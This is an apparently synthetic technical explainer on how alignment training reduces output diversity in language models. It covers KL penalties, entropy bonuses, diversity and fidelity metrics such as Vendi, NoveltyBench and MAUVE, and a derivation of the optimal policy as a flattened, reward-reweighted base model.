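# Output diversity and fidelity to the base model in aligned language models: what KL penalties and entropy bonuses can reach, and how to measure it

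## Base models, alignment training and the loss of variety

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The result is called the base model. It continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it again on demonstrations of good answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards that a program can check. This second stage, called alignment training or post-training, makes the answers more useful, but it also tends to make them more alike and moves the model away from the distribution over text that it first learned.

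*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the change with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Losing the extra text is harmless, but the same kind of training can also remove variety that people want in stories, suggestions or answers to contested questions. Distinguishing harmless losses from harmful ones requires a few definitions.

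### Responses as a probability distribution

Given a prompt x, a model assigns a probability to every possible response y. It builds that probability one token at a time, as a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

To sample a response, software draws a token at random from the model's distribution, appends it to the prompt, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Two responses to the same prompt can therefore differ. Diversity here means how much the responses to one prompt vary, not how much responses differ between prompts.

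Most systems let the user adjust sampling with a temperature T. Each next-token probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. Values of T above 1 make the probabilities more even. The rescaling is done separately at each token, so it doesn't depend on how many good continuations could follow that token. Sampling at temperature T therefore generally differs from raising the probabilities of whole responses to the power 1/T.

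The Shannon entropy of a distribution π, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero when one response has all the probability and largest when all responses are equally likely. With natural logarithms, exp(H) is the effective number of equally likely responses, so an entropy of 0.693 corresponds to two.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and the answer depends on which of the two supplies the average. Write π for the policy, the model in training, and π_ref for the reference policy, a fixed model that it should stay near. Then:

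- reverse KL: KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]
- forward KL: KL(π_ref || π) = Σ π_ref(y) log [π_ref(y) / π(y)]

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The table compares four policies with this reference. The cross-entropy column shows the average of −log π_ref over each policy's own responses. Reverse KL is this cross-entropy minus the policy's entropy.

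| Policy (A, B) | Entropy | Cross-entropy to the reference | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.362 | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| 1.0, 0.0 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 | infinite |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.193 |

The bottom two policies have exactly the same reverse KL from the reference, though one never gives B and the other gives A and B equally often. So a limit on reverse KL does not determine how varied the responses are. Forward KL separates the two sharply, because it averages over the reference policy's responses and becomes infinite if the policy gives any of them zero probability.

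### Rewards, and the two controls

Lambert divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning needs a score r(x, y) for each response y to a prompt x. For preferences, the score comes from a reward model, which developers fit to human choices between pairs of answers. For mathematics or code, it can come from checking the final answer or running the test suite.

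If training maximised the reward alone, it would push all the probability towards the highest-scoring response, including one that scores well only because of a flaw in the reward. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises a given departure from the reference. The exact maximiser of this objective is π_ref reweighted by the exponential of r/β. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe the standard recipe, in which π_ref is the supervised fine-tuned model, frozen before reinforcement learning starts. They also point out that reverse KL becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference. The penalty for dropping a response that the reference often gives is only finite,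 as the third row of the table shows.

Three algorithms account for much of the practice.

- **Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** samples responses and uses a second, learned model to estimate how much better each token turned out than expected. It then updates the policy, and it clips the ratio of new to old token probabilities so that no single update moves far. In preference training, developers usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward token by token.
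- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** does without the second model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one by its distance from the group's mean reward, in units of the group's standard deviation. The KL penalty enters as a separate term.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples. It uses the exact maximiser above to express the reward through the ratio of π to π_ref, which turns training into a classification problem on stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The coefficient β survives inside the loss.

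The second control is an entropy bonus, which adds η H(π) to the objective, where η is the entropy coefficient. This directly rewards the policy for spreading out its probability. The bonus overlaps with the KL penalty because reverse KL includes the negative of the policy's entropy. A KL penalty of strength β therefore contains an entropy bonus of the same strength, along with a pull towards responses that have high probability under the reference model.

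Developers do not always use a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, OLMo 3, a fully open model family, and Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral AI, were trained without the KL term. Magistral was also trained without entropy regularisation, while Qwen 3's developers used it to keep the model's entropy steady or rising during training.

### What a frontier is

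Fidelity to the base model costs nothing if nobody asks for anything else, since an untouched base model is at distance zero from itself. The trade-off begins once the policy also has to earn reward. Suppose five trained policies all reach the same average reward, with these (invented) measurements:

| Policy | Reverse KL to the base model (lower is closer) | Sequence entropy (higher is more varied) | Position |
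|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | 10 | on the frontier |
| P2 | 4 | 14 | on the frontier |
| P3 | 5 | 12 | dominated by P2 |
| P4 | 8 | 17 | on the frontier |
| P5 | 9 | 9 | dominated by all the others |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. P2 is both closer to the base model and more varied than P3, so there is no reason to choose P3. The frontier, or Pareto frontier, consists of the points that no other point dominates. Moving along it from P1 to P4 increases both entropy and distance from the base model, and which point is best depends on the use. P1, P2 and P4 form the frontier of the five trained policies, but a sixth policy could dominate any of them. The attainable frontier consists of the points that no possible distribution on responses dominates.

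### How much variety alignment training removes

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between Llama-3-8B and its aligned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, a paper on combining base and aligned models during decoding. They sampled ten responses from each model to each of a set of open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then used a clustering method to group responses with the same meaning, and a separate reward model to score every response for quality.

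Ten samples from the base model fell into 8.13 distinct clusters on average, 3.15 times as many as the aligned model's 2.58. This ratio probably understates the difference in variety, because ten samples cannot yield more than ten clusters and the base model was near that limit. Average reward rose from 1.28 for the base model to 7.62 for the aligned model. It is safer to describe this as a rise of 6.34 points than as a 5.95-fold increase, because pairwise preferences determine only differences between reward scores and leave the zero point arbitrary.

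Consistent with this finding, *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which preference-tuned models gave less varied wording and meaning for the same input than base or supervised fine-tuned models. Raising the temperature can partly restore variety. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that this consistently increased diversity and entropy, but noticeably less so when the prompt carried the full chat template that aligned models normally receive.

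### Is it a loss at all?

A count of clusters treats off-topic responses as equal to good ones. If three of ten base model responses wander off the subject in three different directions, they add three clusters. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of variety after alignment is the loss of such responses, and that much of the rest is variety that now appears within a single answer instead of across several.

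They compared the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from web forums, with five samples per question. By a simple measure of shared words, the average similarity among a model's answers rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model on the controversial questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the forum questions. But the chat model's answers were also longer, by a factor of about eleven on the controversial questions and almost four on the forum questions. GPT-4 then judged, on the forum questions, how much of the information in the base answers each chat answer covered, and how helpful those base answers were. The base answers that contained information missing from the chat answer were mostly unhelpful.

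The stances changed similarly. On the controversial questions, most base-model answers took one side, yes or no, while most chat-model answers presented both. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different samples carry different views, to Overton pluralism, where one response presents the range of reasonable views.

They then tested whether the base model could produce the aligned answers without further training. With worked examples and a short summary of the target answer in the prompt, the best of five base responses had an average word similarity of 0.33 to the chat answer on the forum questions, compared with 0.34 between the chat model's own answers. The test is lenient because it compares a best-of-five score with an average and includes a summary of the answer in the prompt. The result supports the claim that the base model can produce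 such answers, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it would.

Independent evidence supports the quality-control half of the argument. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measured diversity only among outputs that were good enough, and found more of it after post-training than before. Preference-tuned models had more repetition among their good outputs than supervised fine-tuned models did, but they produced enough additional good outputs to make up for it.

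How much of the lost diversity can be explained by the removal of wrong answers depends on the task. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured diversity over all answers and over the correct ones alone. Removing errors cannot explain a loss of diversity among correct answers. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, 83% of the drop remained when only correct answers were counted. The share was 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on one coding benchmark and less than 10% on another, HumanEval. By measures built for code, however, the aligned model's correct HumanEval programs were still similar in structure.

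That remaining loss of diversity can reduce the benefit of sampling several answers. Two of the models were about 49% accurate on algebra problems, but one had twice the diversity among its correct answers. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the more diverse model's accuracy by 15% and the other's by 7%.

The overview that Lake and colleagues describe is a good substitute for variety when someone wants to understand a dispute, but not when someone asks for ten different stories. Their experiments covered only question answering in English, with models of up to 7B parameters. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which reduces the variety of both models' outputs before any comparison.

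Karouzos and colleagues also recorded when the variety disappeared. In the reasoning line of Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, measured by the average distance in meaning between answers, and the later reinforcement learning stage changed it by about 4%. If developers use the fine-tuned model as π_ref, as is standard, even a very strong KL penalty only keeps the policy close to a model that has already lost most of its variety, not to the base model.

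### Is the base model a fair standard?

The base model's output may itself be less varied than the text it learned from. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) tested OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families with public training data. They took prefixes of three to five tokens from the training text and compared the models' continuations with the two to four tokens that followed in the text.

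A single prefix rarely has enough real continuations to estimate their entropy. Wu and Farnia therefore computed the entropy of the prefix–continuation pairs and subtracted the entropy of the prefixes, using a version of entropy that counts similar texts as partly the same. They report the exponential of the result, which is an effective number of distinguishable continuations. For OLMo, this number was 339 in the training data and 297 in text sampled token by token from the model, about 12% lower. For Pythia and GPT-Neo, the shortfall was about 8%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, gave a far larger shortfall in all three families.

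The continuations were only two to four tokens long, and the numbers depend on the chosen measure of similarity, so these results don't establish the size of the gap for essays or dialogues. But the direction of the gap was the same in every family and with every decoding method. If that direction holds for longer text, a policy with more entropy than its base model could be recovering some of the range of human writing that pretraining lost, and a penalty on distance from the base model would still penalize it for doing so.

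A developer who wants to preserve variety has two coefficients to set, β to keep the model near a reference model and η to spread probability out. The central question is whether every point on the frontier between fidelity and diversity is achievable with some setting of the two.

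## Choosing the measures of fidelity and diversity

Whether β and η can reach the whole frontier depends on how we measure fidelity and diversity. Suppose a policy tells only one joke but words it in a thousand ways. Its sequence entropy, the Shannon entropy over whole responses, is high, but a measure that counts distinct jokes would show no diversity. Measures of fidelity can disagree just as much, so a policy can lie on the frontier for one pair of measures and well inside it for another.

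### What each fidelity measure punishes

The formulas below are for a single prompt. E_π is an average over the policy's responses, and E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses.

| Measure | Formula | Punishes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | E_π[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)] | responses that the policy gives far more often than the reference | responses that the policy no longer gives |
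| Forward KL | E_ref[log π_ref(y) − log π(y)] | responses that the policy no longer gives | how bad any newly added responses are |
| Cross-entropy to the reference | −E_π[log π_ref(y)] | responses that are improbable under the reference | any loss of variety |
| Retained capability | policy's benchmark score ÷ base model's score | lost skills | changes that leave benchmark scores alone |

Suppose a policy drops responses that make up 90% of the reference's output and keeps the rest in the same relative proportions. Its reverse KL is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3 nats, which is small for a response of several hundred tokens, but its forward KL is infinite. Now suppose the policy follows the reference half the time and writes gibberish the other half. Its forward KL is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however bad the gibberish is, while its reverse KL grows without limit as the gibberish becomes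 less probable under the reference.

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses the two divergences in this way to separate two kinds of error in machine text, producing text that people would not write and failing to produce the text they would. It also notes that KL is often infinite in practice. Nucleus sampling, for example, discards the least likely tokens at each step and so gives many responses zero probability. A KL value therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

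Cross-entropy is easy to compute because it needs only samples and a model to score them. Researchers who work on diffusion language models, which refine a whole sequence instead of writing it token by token, often report the exponential of its per-token value, called generative perplexity. Lower values are supposed to be better. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show that a generator gets the lowest possible value, lower even than the scoring model's own samples, by always repeating the one sequence to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. They also built a generator that cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a fixed order. It scored 19.6, compared with 20.7 for a trained diffusion model and 17.1 for real web text.

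Reverse KL equals cross-entropy minus entropy, which explains the failure. If reverse KL stays fixed and entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token, generative perplexity falls by 26% with no gain in fidelity. In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) reversed the ranking of three diffusion models by slightly changing their sampling temperatures. They recommend comparing models at equal entropy or equal perplexity, where the ordering by KL is unambiguous. But they compute entropy from word frequencies within each text, and have to assume that this ranks models in the same order as sequence entropy. Franca and Tong's 400-token generator violates that assumption. Its word-frequency entropy is 5.93, higher than real text's 5.48, but its sequence entropy is zero.

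Retained capability is closer to what users notice than distance from the base model is, and the two need not move together. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. Reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its supervised starting point and made its outputs less varied, but the policy generalised better to the news articles. Benchmarks, however, cover only the skills someone thought to test. A KL value is similarly limited, because a small distance on the training prompts does not guarantee a small distance on others.

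### The base model and the reference policy

The reverse KL in a training log is usually the distance from the reference policy, which may not be the base model. Kirk and colleagues, for example, penalised distance from the supervised fine-tuned model, with β = 0.05. Even the label π_base can mislead, because some papers use it for a model that has already been aligned. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) uses it for the model from which reinforcement learning starts, which in one of the paper's two setups is Meta's already aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

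A simple identity connects the two distances, with π0 for the base model:

KL(π || π0) = KL(π || π_ref) + E_π[log π_ref(y) − log π0(y)]

Suppose the base model gives responses A and B equally often, while the earlier reference policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. A policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.037 nats from the reference but 0.368 nats from the base model. The reference is 0.193 nats from the base model, so adding the two smaller distances gives 0.230, which is less than 0.368 because the last term of the identity averages over the policy's responses, not the reference's. A policy that returned to equal probabilities would match the base model exactly and still be penalized for being 0.223 nats from the reference.

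Reporting both distances takes little extra work. A developer samples responses from the policy, computes their log-probabilities under the policy, the reference and the base model, and averages the differences. The report should also include KL(π_ref || π0), estimated from the reference's own samples, which shows how far the model had moved before reinforcement learning began. All three models need the same tokeniser and prompt text. If the prompt contains chat-template markers that the base model rarely saw in training, part of the measured distance comes from the template.

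*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and on the variety of finished outputs. A single before-and-after comparison would mix these effects, which is another reason to measure each stage separately.

### Whole responses and single tokens

The KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses is a sum of next-token divergences along the policy's own text:

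KL(π || π_ref) = E_π[ Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎) || π_ref(· | x, y₍<t₎)) ]

Here y₍<t₎ is the text before token t. The sum grows with the length of the response. At 0.02 nats per token, it is 1 nat for a 50-token response and 10 nats for a 500-token response.

Dividing by the number of tokens removes that effect but introduces another. Suppose a policy always opens with the same sentence, which contributes 6 nats to its KL from the reference, and then continues exactly as the reference would. Its KL per token is 0.1 nats if responses are 60 tokens long and 0.01 nats if they are 600. The policy looks ten times closer to the reference with the longer responses, though it has lost the same choice of opening in both cases.

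Alignment training often makes answers longer, so neither whole-response KL nor per-token KL is enough alone. Sequence entropy has the same problem because it is also a sum over tokens. The frontier should use whole-response KL, because the training objective penalises it, but a report should also give the mean response length and the per-token KL. It should state how it averaged the per-token KL, because dividing total KL by total tokens gives long responses more weight than averaging each response's per-token KL.

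### Seven measures of diversity

| Measure | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence entropy | −Σ π(y) log π(y) | any difference, including wording |
| Class entropy | −Σ P(c) log P(c) | many meanings, given about equally often |
| Mean embedding distance | average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of samples | samples that lie far apart in meaning |
| Distinct n-grams | different n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the samples | new sequences of words |
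| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ) | many samples that are unlike each other |
| Distinct answers in k samples | number of different classes among the k samples | more meanings, however rare each one is |
| Coverage (pass@k) | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, averaged over prompts | a chance of success on more prompts |

A class c is a group of responses that mean the same thing, and P(c) is its total probability. An embedding eᵢ is a vector that a separate model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. An n-gram is a run of n words or tokens. The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between samples, divided by the number of samples. The probability that a single response is correct is p.

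Sequence entropy equals class entropy plus the average entropy of the wording within each class. Suppose each joke is a class. A policy that tells one joke in a thousand equally likely wordings has a sequence entropy of 6.9 nats and a class entropy of zero. A policy that tells twenty equally likely jokes, each in fixed words, has 3.0 nats of both. Sequence entropy therefore ranks the first policy as more diverse, even though it tells only one joke. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus both act on sequence entropy, while most users care more about classes.

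Distinct n-grams also measure diversity of wording. Kirk and colleagues average over n from 1 to 5 and correct the measure's bias towards shorter outputs. The corrected measure still doesn't account for meaning, so random words would score very well.

Embedding measures are meant to capture meaning without sorting responses into classes. *The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts a standard ecological measure of diversity, the exponential of the entropy of the species present. The score is 1 if all samples are identical and equals the number of samples if they are completely dissimilar. If similarity is 1 within a class and 0 between classes, the score is the exponential of the sample's class entropy.

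Averaging distances can give a different ranking. Suppose policy A gives two unrelated ideas equally often (cosine similarity 0), and policy B gives ten related ideas equally often (similarity 0.5 between any two). For a large sample:

| | Policy A: two ideas | Policy B: ten ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding distance | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Class entropy | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 5.3 |

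Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested this kind of behaviour systematically. They classified 21 embedding-based measures and built datasets of 10,000 items that differed only in variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) or disparity (how far apart the categories are). Mean pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Graph entropy, which summarises a graph built over the embeddings, did best overall. This ranking may not hold for sets as small as ten or sixteen answers to one prompt, but the three components help to interpret any diversity score. The number of distinct answers mostly reflects variety, class entropy reflects variety and balance, and neither reflects disparity.

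Counting distinct answers requires a rule for when two answers are the same. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, including requests for a riddle or a capital city in Africa. Its classifier was trained on 1,000 labelled pairs of answers and agreed with human labels on 79% of another 100 pairs. The benchmark uses this classifier to compare each new answer with one random member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Classifier errors can therefore give a model a count above 1 even when its ten answers are all equivalent.

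Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from 20 models, mostly from 2024, at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers per prompt and Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.04. The expected number of distinct answers in k samples is Σ [1 − (1 − P(c))ᵏ], summed over all classes of answer c, where P(c) is the probability that a sample falls in class c. This number rises with k, so counts from different values of k are not comparable. With ten samples, a class with probability 0.01 has only about a 10% chance of appearing.

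Coverage measures variety only if it leads to a correct answer. Suppose one model always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest, while another solves every question with probability 0.2. The first model is three times as accurate on a single attempt. With 16 attempts per question, the first model's coverage is still 60%, while the second's is 97%.

Song and colleagues tracked coverage and the number of distinct final answers during reinforcement learning on mathematics, and compared both with the results from an equal number of samples from the starting model. The model in training solved questions faster at first but had solved fewer by the end. It also gave fewer distinct answers to questions it had not yet solved. Coverage can't measure that last effect, because it is zero on an unsolved question no matter how many different wrong answers the model has given. Mathematics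 suits this kind of counting because the starting models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even when sampled many times.

### Within a prompt and across prompts

For any diversity measure D, Kirk and colleagues distinguish two quantities:

- per-input diversity: D of the K responses to one prompt, averaged over N prompts
- cross-input diversity: D of a set that contains one response to each of the N prompts

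The study sampled K = 16 outputs for each of N = 500 prompts. A model that answered each prompt with a different fixed sentence would have no per-input diversity but high cross-input diversity.

The entropy of responses across prompts equals the average entropy within a prompt plus the mutual information between prompt and response, which measures how much a response reveals about its prompt. A policy that learns to follow instructions more closely can therefore become more varied across prompts while becoming less varied within each. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reduced per-input diversity substantially compared with supervised fine-tuning. It also reduced cross-input diversity on some measures, though by less, which suggests that the policy wrote somewhat similar text whatever the prompt.

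The frontier should use within-prompt diversity, because the KL penalty is also computed for each prompt separately. Pooling responses to many prompts before counting n-grams mixes within-prompt diversity with differences between prompts. Variety within a single response is a third kind, and the 400-token generator has plenty of it even though it always gives the same response.

### Quality as a third axis

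Uniform noise has the highest entropy that any policy can reach, which is 1,082 nats for strings of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Without some measure of quality, the frontier would run from the base model towards noise.

One remedy is to count only acceptable responses. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* does this for 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a value, and two valid programs are equivalent if they return the same values. The simpler of the paper's two scores is:

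effective diversity = number of non-equivalent valid programs ÷ number of samples

Such a score falls at both extremes of temperature, because a model tends to repeat the same program at very low temperatures and to produce programs that fail at very high ones. The base model looked the most varied in the Llama 3.1 8B family by mean embedding distance, even though very few of its programs were valid.

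The paper's pairwise version for code needs more care because invalid programs can raise the score. It gives two programs a distance of 1 if both are valid and not equivalent, or if only one is valid. A model that returns five working copies of one program and five programs that crash therefore scores 0.56, while a model that returns ten working copies scores 0. The simpler score gives both models 0.1. For natural language, the paper avoids this problem by multiplying the dissimilarity of two texts by the quality of each.

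NoveltyBench combines quality and diversity differently, through a model of a user who asks for another answer with probability 0.8 after each one. Its utility score is:

utilityₖ = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8ᵏ) × Σᵢ 0.8ⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale of 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer belongs to a new class and 0 otherwise. With ten answers, the first has 22% of the weight and the last has 3%. Llama-3.2-1B had the highest number of distinct answers of the 20 models, at 6.74, but a utility of only 2.81. Gemma-2-2b had 5.66 distinct answers and the highest utility, at 4.63.

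A combined score like this is useful for picking one model, but the choice of 0.8 fixes how much quality a new answer is worth. The score also doesn't show whether a change came from quality or variety. Keeping reward as a separate axis and comparing policies at equal reward avoids both problems. In their work on combining base and aligned models, Wang and colleagues paired 11 diversity measures with two quality measures and examined each of the 22 trade-offs separately.

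### Precision and recall

A plot of KL against entropy shows how far a policy has moved from the reference and how spread out it is, but not how much of the reference's output it still covers. Suppose a reference gives five responses, A to E, with probabilities 0.64, 0.01, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.19. One policy gives only A and B, equally often, and another gives only C and D, equally often. Both have an entropy of 0.69 nats and a reverse KL of 1.83 nats, so they share a point on the plot. But the first policy covers 65% of the reference's output, and the second covers 16%.

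Those percentages are the recall of the two policies. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) brought precision and recall from image generation to language models. Precision is the share of the model's output that the reference could have produced, and recall is the share of the reference's output that the model could have produced.

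Taken literally, precision and recall would both equal 1 for any two language models sampled without truncation, because such models assign every text some probability. Le Bronnec and colleagues therefore estimate the region that each distribution covers. They take 4,000 texts from each, convert them to embeddings, and draw a ball around each embedding, with a radius equal to the distance to its fourth-nearest neighbour from the same source. Precision is the share of the model's texts that fall inside the reference's balls, and recall is the share of the reference's texts that fall inside the model's balls. Both values depend on the choice of embedding, and larger balls push them towards 1.

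Measured against real web text, chat models' continuations had higher precision and lower recall than those of their pretrained counterparts. In another test, models wrote Wikipedia-style biographies. Adding example biographies to the prompt restored much of the chat models' recall, so at least some of the missing range was still available to them.

Precision and recall of this kind ignore how often each text occurs. *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers* (2019) takes frequency into account with a curve, called a divergence frontier. For a reference distribution P and a model distribution Q, it uses a third distribution R and considers the pairs of divergences from P to R and from Q to R. MAUVE takes R from mixtures of the two:

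R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for λ between 0 and 1

Since R mixes both distributions, KL(P || R) and KL(Q || R) remain finite even if P and Q don't overlap. Pillutla and colleagues prove that these mixtures give the best attainable pairs of divergences over every possible R. In practice, they group embedded texts into clusters and compare how often texts from each source fall in each cluster. The MAUVE score is the area under a rescaled version of the curve, and it equals 1 only if the two distributions are identical. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) proves that the divergence frontier becomes a precision–recall curve when Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL, replaces KL and its exponent goes to infinity.

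Unlike the frontier between fidelity and diversity, a divergence frontier holds the policy fixed and varies R, so each policy has its own curve. The curve shows which kind of error a policy makes. For the news model Grover, nucleus sampling produced slightly less implausible text than plain sampling but covered less of the range of human writing.

Reducing the curve to one number hides whether precision or recall is low. Le Bronnec and colleagues used a reference made up of world and sports news. One test set had only world news, so its recall was low. Another added business and science articles to the two original topics, so its precision was low. The two sets had almost identical MAUVE scores. MAUVE and precision-recall metrics usually take human text as the reference, but measuring fidelity to the base model requires samples from that model instead.

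### Matching measures to purposes

Creative writing needs different ideas, so the number of distinct answers matters more than sequence entropy. Recall can show whether whole kinds of story have disappeared. For repeated attempts at hard problems, most of the base model's text is irrelevant as long as the policy keeps its other skills and can still find a correct answer.

In survey simulation, a model stands in for human respondents. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* notes that simulated populations have to capture the range of concepts found among varied individuals. The best entropy is therefore that of the human population, not the highest attainable, and people's answers are a better reference than the base model's. Forward KL suits this purpose because it heavily penalises the loss of a minority view and is easy to calculate when the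 answer options are fixed.

| Purpose | Fidelity measure | Diversity measure | Quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | whole-response reverse KL to the base model, with recall against its samples | distinct answers in k samples | reader ratings or a reward model |
| Survey simulation | forward KL from the human answer distribution | class entropy across simulated respondents, compared with the human value | share of valid answers |
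| Repeated attempts at hard problems | retained capability on other tasks | coverage at the affordable k, with the number of distinct final answers | correctness, already part of coverage |

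## Deriving the best attainable trade-off

An ideal learner, which can represent any probability distribution over responses, can reach the whole frontier by adjusting the KL penalty and entropy bonus. This holds if we measure the trade-off by the quantities in the training objective, which are expected reward, sequence entropy and reverse KL from the base model. A short algebraic proof gives a formula that shows how each coefficient changes the policy.

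The derivation below treats one prompt at a time and uses the base model π0 as the reference. It assumes that π0 gives every response nonzero probability and that the number of possible responses is finite, as it is when responses have a maximum length.

### Entropy and fidelity without a reward

Suppose first that all responses earn the same reward. The frontier then consists of the policies with the highest entropy at each permitted distance from the base model:

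maximise H(π) subject to KL(π || π0) ≤ K

The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit K with a price on KL. The learner then maximises η H(π) − β KL(π || π0), and a higher ratio of β to η corresponds to a tighter limit. Reverse KL equals cross-entropy minus entropy, so this objective is the same as:

(β + η) H(π) + β E_π[log π0(y)]

Let s = β/(β+η), the flattening exponent, and let π_s be the base model with every response's probability raised to the power s and rescaled:

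π_s(y) = π0(y)^s / Z_s, where Z_s = Σ π0(y)^s

Substituting π_s into the objective turns it into:

(β + η) [log Z_s − KL(π || π_s)]

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_s is the unique best policy. No policy at least as close to the base model as π_s can have more entropy, because it would score higher than π_s.

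At s = 1 the solution is the base model itself, and at s = 0 it is the uniform distribution. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove the equivalent result that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the closest to the original is the original raised to a power. They also show that entropy rises steadily as the exponent falls.

For example, suppose a base model gives three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

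| s | A | B | C | Entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.802 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.523 | 0.279 | 0.198 | 1.016 | 0.076 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.324 |

Going from s = 1 to s = 0.5 adds 0.214 nats of entropy and 0.076 nats of KL. Going on to s = 0 adds only another 0.083 nats of entropy but another 0.249 nats of KL. At any point on the curve, entropy rises β/η times as fast as KL, and this ratio is 9 at s = 0.9, 1 at s = 0.5 and 1/9 at s = 0.1. A small increase in entropy therefore requires very little KL near the base model and much more near the uniform distribution.

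### Adding the reward

With a reward r(y), the objective becomes:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π || π0) + η H(π)

The same substitution gives the optimal policy and a simple expression for the score of any other policy:

π_opt(y) = π0(y)^s exp(r(y)/(β+η)) / Z

J(π) = (β + η) [log Z − KL(π || π_opt)]

Z is again the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting η = 0 makes s equal to 1 and gives the formula for a KL penalty alone, π0 reweighted by exp(r/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it without calculus from the fact that KL is never negative. He also traces the formula through statistical physics, control theory and reinforcement learning, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered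 it.

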